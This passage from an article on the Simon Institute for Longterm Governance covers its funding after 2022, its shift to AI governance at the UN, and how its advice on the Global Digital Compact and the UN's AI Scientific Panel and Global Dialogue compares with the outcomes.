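He had similar questions about the workshop with CSER and about the word "mandates", which the founders used for their work with the UN and the Swiss government. He withdrew part of that complaint after reading about the Swiss grant. He found the opening sections "fake-ish" and too wordy, and was not sure whether the founders were thinking unclearly or only writing in an unfamiliar dialect. He wanted an estimate of how much better $4 million would make *Our Common Agenda*. In his own rough model, the institute would influence the agenda, the agenda would influence the Sustainable Development Goals, and the goals would influence foreign aid, but he guessed that this was wrong. He had once tried to find out how governments chose those goals and how much the goals had affected American aid, and could not tell.

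Despite this, Sempere thought the work on *Our Common Agenda* and with the Swiss government could be "fairly to very exciting". He considered a grant reasonable for a funder who accepts many failures in return for a few large successes.

Seifert thanked Sempere for "very reasonable critiques" and said he had meant to respond in depth, but that it was never the best use of his time. He added that the criticism was helping the institute improve how it wrote for the movement, and that the institute had now secured about two years of funding. He said its blog would give some idea of its work, but conceded that Sempere might "understandably remain on the fence". He did not answer the questions about the UN and the institute's share of the credit. The founders had said in the review that they would defend their focus on the UN in a separate post.

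Sempere later said he still didn't think his comment had been "exactly wrong", but he thought it had shown too little respect for the difficulty of running an organisation and had set a bar that was "in some sense inhuman". He said he would now give such feedback in private. He did not withdraw his doubts about the UN.

### Grants since 2022

The two years of funding probably came from two awards. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022), which had earlier turned the institute down, recommended a grant of $381,000 in the first half of that year. The other award was $820,000 from the FTX Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's page on the institute. Together they came to about $1.2 million, nearly twice the smallest of the three budgets.

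It is uncertain whether the institute got the $820,000. The forum page listed it as "received" by July 2022, but used the same word for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's award, for which it cited an announcement of recommendations. The Future Fund was the grant-making arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It opened in February 2022, and its staff resigned on 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarising a Reuters report, some researchers lost money the fund had promised them, while others tried to return grants before anyone could order them to.

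FTX's bankruptcy estate then tried to recover its donations, starting with the largest recipients. The EA Forum post *FTX examiner report* quotes a finding that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. According to the post, many recipients of less than $50,000 had received demand letters, so a grant of $820,000 was unlikely to be too small to pursue. The American deadline for such lawsuits has since passed, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. One commenter on that post thought recipients in other countries might still face claims under their own laws, which could matter to an organisation in Geneva. There is no public record of whether the Simon Institute kept, returned or never received the money.

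The largest confirmed award came in April 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* records a recommended grant of $1,461,194 over two years under the foundation's programme on risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the same award and describes the institute's work as fostering international cooperation on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

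Tallinn's support also continued. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $364,000 for the institute, and the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists another $400,000. After the 2024 round, the fund suggested in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* that other donors could usefully add $190,000 to $450,000.

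The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators, called recommenders, estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant. Software turns their estimates into proposed amounts, which Tallinn can adjust. The fund explained that this method favours applicants whom at least one recommender is excited to fund, so an award doesn't imply broad agreement. In 2025 the institute's whole $400,000 came from the main group of recommenders. Two groups that gave special attention to fairness and freedom proposed nothing for the institute, and averaging everyone's views also produced no proposed funding. The fund also warned that some recommendations might never become grants.

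From 2022 to 2025, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $2.6 million in grants to the institute, while the founders had wanted roughly $4 million by 2025. More than half of the recommended money came in 2024 or later, under a programme for AI. None of it came from Geneva's wealthy foundations, whose presence had been one of the founders' reasons for choosing the city. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce the results of its next round in autumn 2026, and no award to the institute from that round is known.

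## The turn to AI governance at the United Nations

In 2023 the Simon Institute narrowed its work from global catastrophic risks in general to AI. According to its 2025 profile on Digital Watch, a site that follows digital policy, it did so because it recognised AI "as one of the most consequential technologies of our time". That reason could also apply to biotechnology, another field in which the founders had wanted to hire specialists. Their projects for the UN in 2022 and 2023 help explain the choice.

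### From disaster risk to AI

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) was then running a midterm review of the Sendai Framework, governments' 2015–2030 agreement on reducing disaster risk. The institute contributed a study on biotechnology and AI, *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), and spoke at the review's high-level meeting. The study argued that the risks of new technologies had often been small compared with their benefits but no longer were, and that governments were struggling to keep up. It also placed existential risk within the scope of the Sendai Framework. On that reading, governments already had a basis for working on the problem without a new treaty.

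Seifert co-wrote a related report, published in September 2023. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) assesses which of the 302 hazards in a UN catalogue could escalate into a global catastrophe, such as one that kills a tenth of humanity. That is about 800 million people, compared with the 6 to 20 million deaths the report attributes to COVID-19. The assessment drew on a literature review, two rounds of expert consultation and 254 survey responses. Ten hazards met this criterion, including deadly pandemics, nuclear winter, volcanic gases and harmful algal blooms. Such hazards tend to grow exponentially, cross borders and overwhelm the services that respond to them. The report concludes that governments plan too much for frequent, manageable disasters, and suggests looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that stop a crisis from growing.

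AI was not one of the ten. The authors noted that the catalogue did not seem to include AI hazards, so the people they surveyed could not choose any. They added AI separately, along with climate change, as a process that can create or worsen other hazards. The literature they reviewed was about catastrophic and existential risk, a field whose researchers had worried about AI for years, and the Simon Institute paid for the review and the survey. The report is therefore weak evidence for putting AI first, but it shows that a UN office was willing to publish the idea.

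AI also came up in three workshops on "future-proofing the UN", which the institute held in late 2022 and early 2023 for officials, national delegates, academics and companies. By the institute's account, AI governance emerged from them as an important subject to raise in the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a planned agreement on digital cooperation. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave diplomats a new reason to ask about AI. Money may also have influenced the institute's shift to AI, since the field had wealthy longtermist funders, but Open Philanthropy did not make its grant for this work until April 2024, after the shift.

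### Courses, research and private advice

Much of the institute's AI work is teaching. It has run a three-part briefing series for diplomatic missions in Geneva and courses in English and French for missions in New York. It has also given live demonstrations of AI systems and briefings on narrower subjects, such as compute governance (regulating AI through the chips and data centres it needs).

One of the New York courses was held on 6 and 7 February 2024 with the UN's training institute, UNITAR, and Costa Rica's mission. According to UNITAR (2024), it drew over 60 participants from dozens of countries and was meant to prepare them for negotiating the Compact. Stauffer and his colleague Belinda Cleeland began with a technical introduction, joined by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind. They then covered risks and opportunities, followed by ways of governing AI, and led exercises in which participants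 worked through scenarios of how the UN might influence the technology. An adviser from the office of the UN's technology envoy spoke in the last session.

This was much closer to the founders' original plan than most of their first-year events. The participants were diplomats with a negotiation ahead of them, and they spent hours on the subject. UNITAR reported who attended and what they covered, but gave no figures on what they learned or later used.

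The institute mostly researches how to design international institutions for AI. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, which Stauffer co-wrote with Velasco, Martinet and many others, is about the meetings that governments have held on AI since 2023. Stauffer and Seifert's colleague Jan Pieter Snoeij is a fellow working on the economics of AI, according to his Tech Policy Press profile. In September 2023, the institute held a workshop with the UN Futures Lab Network to bring technical and policy people together, and participants considered how frontier technologies might develop.

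The institute also advises individual policymakers in private, work that depends on their trust. Luma's *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, the invitation to a 2025 event in San Francisco, described the institute as well respected among diplomats for "neutral facilitation". It also argued that the West needed both export controls and better diplomacy "to keep authoritarian AI capabilities in check". An American audience may have found this persuasive, but a Chinese diplomat would not call it neutral. At the time, the institute was trying to design a UN panel that both the United States and China would accept, and was exploring projects to mediate between them. Its practical proposal was mild, asking only that the United States explain its actions more through ordinary diplomatic channels. Still, framing the problem as the West's need to contain authoritarian states gives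 China a reason to avoid the institute as a mediator.

### Advice on the Global Digital Compact

The Compact is the best case for following the institute's advice from input to outcome. According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, it began as a proposal in *Our Common Agenda*, the UN report around which the founders had built their plans in 2022. The institute made its first recommendations in *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* (2023), which lists no individual authors. With this paper, the institute dropped its early refusal to propose policies.

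Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses. The institute explained that developers "grow" these models more than they design them. Developers can't predict which abilities a model will gain from more computing power, or explain how it reaches an answer. The institute concluded that today's problems, such as bias and misinformation, and the feared loss of human control both arise because developers are not accountable and nobody has good tools for looking inside the models. People worried about either could therefore support the same measures.

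This argument is useful at the UN, where many governments care more about inequality than about rogue AI. But it doesn't hold for surveillance, which the paper included among the problems with this common origin, because a government can also spy on its citizens with a well-understood model. The paper also wrongly described Constitutional AI, a method of the AI company Anthropic, as a set of "hard-coded rules". The method trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, which the model can still break. The error is awkward for an organisation that translates AI research for diplomats, because it makes safety sound more like ordinary programming than it is.

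UN negotiators shared the first full text of the Compact, the "zero draft", in April 2024. SebastianSchmidt (2024) summarised the institute's seven-page response on the EA Forum in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*. The institute welcomed the draft's precision and its proposal of four new bodies or mechanisms, but wanted the text to separate narrow AI, built for particular tasks, from advanced AI, so that states could share the benefits of narrow AI widely while being stricter about advanced AI. It also asked for red lines, meaning thresholds beyond which the risks would be unacceptable, and for recognition of what poorer countries contribute to the AI supply chain. It noted that the draft did not specify where or how states would make decisions about AI.

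UN member states adopted the Compact in September 2024. Its outcome for the institute's main requests was mixed:

| The institute's request | What followed |
|---|---|
| AI training for experts from poorer countries (2023) | The Compact promises help with building AI capacity in developing countries |
| Compatible safety standards (2023) | The Compact calls for interoperable AI standards |
| An international forum for AI auditors (2023) | The Compact creates no such forum |
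| Shared reporting of AI incidents (2023) | The Compact sets up no reporting system |
| Separate treatment of narrow and advanced AI (2024) | The Compact makes no such division |
| Red lines (2024) | The Compact contains none |
| A decision on where states will govern AI (2024) | The Compact provides for a dialogue, which has no power to make rules |

The two clearest matches are requests that many others would also have made. The institute had joined 24 other organisations, including DeepMind, the OECD and the Brookings Institution, in a separate text, *GDC submission 25 Stakeholders in the field of Artificial Intelligence*. The negotiators received hundreds of contributions, from senders as different as China and Microsoft. If dozens of them asked for training and the Compact promises training, the text does not show whose request mattered, or whether governments would have promised it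 without being asked.

A match on an unusual request would be better evidence. The institute's most distinctive requests in 2024 were red lines and a division between narrow and advanced AI, and neither made it into the Compact. The institute may still have changed a phrase or helped a delegate defend a paragraph that others wanted to delete. Showing this would require drafts from before and after its advice, with wording that can be traced to it, or a negotiator willing to say what changed their mind. The institute gives some of its advice privately, so much of this evidence may never become public.

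### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Compact's main results for AI were the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The institute's four recommendations in 2023 included neither. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) traces both to the AI Advisory Body that the UN Secretary-General created in 2023. The institute had a chance to shape the panel and the dialogue later, when states had to settle how the two would work.

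By then, Seifert and Stauffer had signed a detailed proposal, a Carnegie Endowment paper of 27 August 2024 that recommended two separate processes (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues 2024). The UN would produce broad reports on AI over a cycle of several years, with governments deeply involved, as in the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. A separate international body would continue to assess the risks of advanced AI every year. Pouget and colleagues reasoned that governments are more likely to accept findings they helped to produce, but that involving them takes too long for a fast-moving technology. They warned against a purely scientist-led process at the UN, since it might water down the findings on risk without gaining the political acceptance that makes the UN worth using.

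In 2025 the institute published a report on how to structure the Panel and the Dialogue and held workshops to support the negotiators. It wanted a panel that could build consensus quickly on new AI capabilities and risks. An Oxford paper, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, offered its own design for the panel, based on lessons from nuclear proliferation, civil aviation and climate change.

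The General Assembly adopted resolution A/RES/79/325 on 26 August 2025. According to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), the Panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity and report annually. At most two may share a nationality or an employer, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. The yearly schedule suits the institute's wish for speed, but it is faster than the UN cycle Seifert had endorsed a year earlier. Because the experts are independent of their governments, the Panel also falls short of the deep involvement by states that he had wanted. It covers a wide range of subjects, as the Carnegie paper proposed.

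The institute could plausibly have influenced the resolution through Costa Rica, which led the negotiations with Spain. The institute had a working relationship with Costa Rica, whose mission had hosted its course in New York eighteen months earlier and whose ambassador, Maritza Chan, had opened the course. But Costa Rica may already have cared about AI and sought out the institute for that reason, and their relationship is not evidence of which ideas they exchanged.

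The Panel first met on 3 March 2026. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Announcing the Panel's preliminary report on 1 July, the UN (2026) listed seven areas, from the science of AI to education, agriculture and child safety. Bengio said in the same announcement that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Extreme risks have evidently remained part of the Panel's public message despite the report's breadth, which the Carnegie paper had feared might crowd them out. The Panel's independence is more open to question. A critic writing for Tech Policy Press objected that three rich governments and a private fund with roots in technology wealth pay for a body that warns about the concentration of AI power.

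The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The co-chairs' summary recorded broad agreement on aims that few governments would oppose in public: narrowing the gap between countries with and without AI, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating more.

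Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) found that the meeting's main product was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", a plan to connect the many existing efforts to govern AI. It judged that the plan could not bind the United States or China, where most of the computing power and advanced AI is, but could help other countries make their rules compatible. At the meeting, Costa Rica suggested reaching a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House thought this could include compatible reporting of AI incidents, similar to what the Simon Institute had recommended in 2023. This resemblance doesn't prove a connection either, since other groups were calling for shared incident reporting by then.

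It is not known what the institute did at the Dialogue. The UN's advisory of 15 June 2026 and Chatham House's account do not mention it, but more than 1,000 organisations were present, so little can be inferred from the omission. According to the advisory, the six months of consultation beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. States will hold the next Dialogue in New York in May 2027, and the Panel is due to publish its first full report that year.

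### Seifert's role and his views on AI

In July 2026 the European Leadership Network still listed Seifert as co-CEO. It describes his work as improving both the international bodies and agreements that govern rapid technological change and the representation of future generations in policy. That description is broader than the institute's present focus, so it may date from before 2023. Stauffer's Manifund profile lists programme and product design in addition to the strategy work the two share, but neither profile separates Seifert's duties from Stauffer's. Stauffer has been more visible than Seifert in the AI work, as a teacher in New York and first author of the hazards report.

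Seifert has said little about AI under his own name. By early 2022 he was advising a fellow member of the effective altruism movement to help people understand that the movement is about more than existential risk from AI. In another comment on the EA Forum, apparently from later that year, he complained that too many people got stuck on abstract questions when most problems needed practical work. He made a partial exception for the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, but wrote that even this might in practice be "a leadership and governance problem".

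Seifert's comment gives a better reason for the institute's change of focus than the official sentence does. If technical researchers find ways to make AI safe, companies and governments still have to use them, even when their rivals don't. An institute with contacts among diplomats could help with that without doing technical research, though governments can't require a safety method that nobody has invented. The comment was a passing guess, and Seifert offered no argument for it.

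Seifert has been sceptical about what AI can do for governance. In a later, undated comment on poverty, he suggested that using AI would not obviously remove the reasons those who govern fail to cooperate, because these are matters of trust between people. He posed this as a question and asked for reactions. He also doubted that a focus on AI would solve the economic and political problems of the poorest areas, and favoured locally run work on education, infrastructure and government.

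The European Leadership Network lists two further items under his name, both undated. One is a podcast episode on AI and existential risk, which covers the dangers of building AI into nuclear weapons systems and which international institutions could regulate it. The other is a commentary written with four other members of a network of younger Europeans interested in existential risk. Despite the words "age of AI" in its title, it compares nuclear weapons with new biotechnologies.
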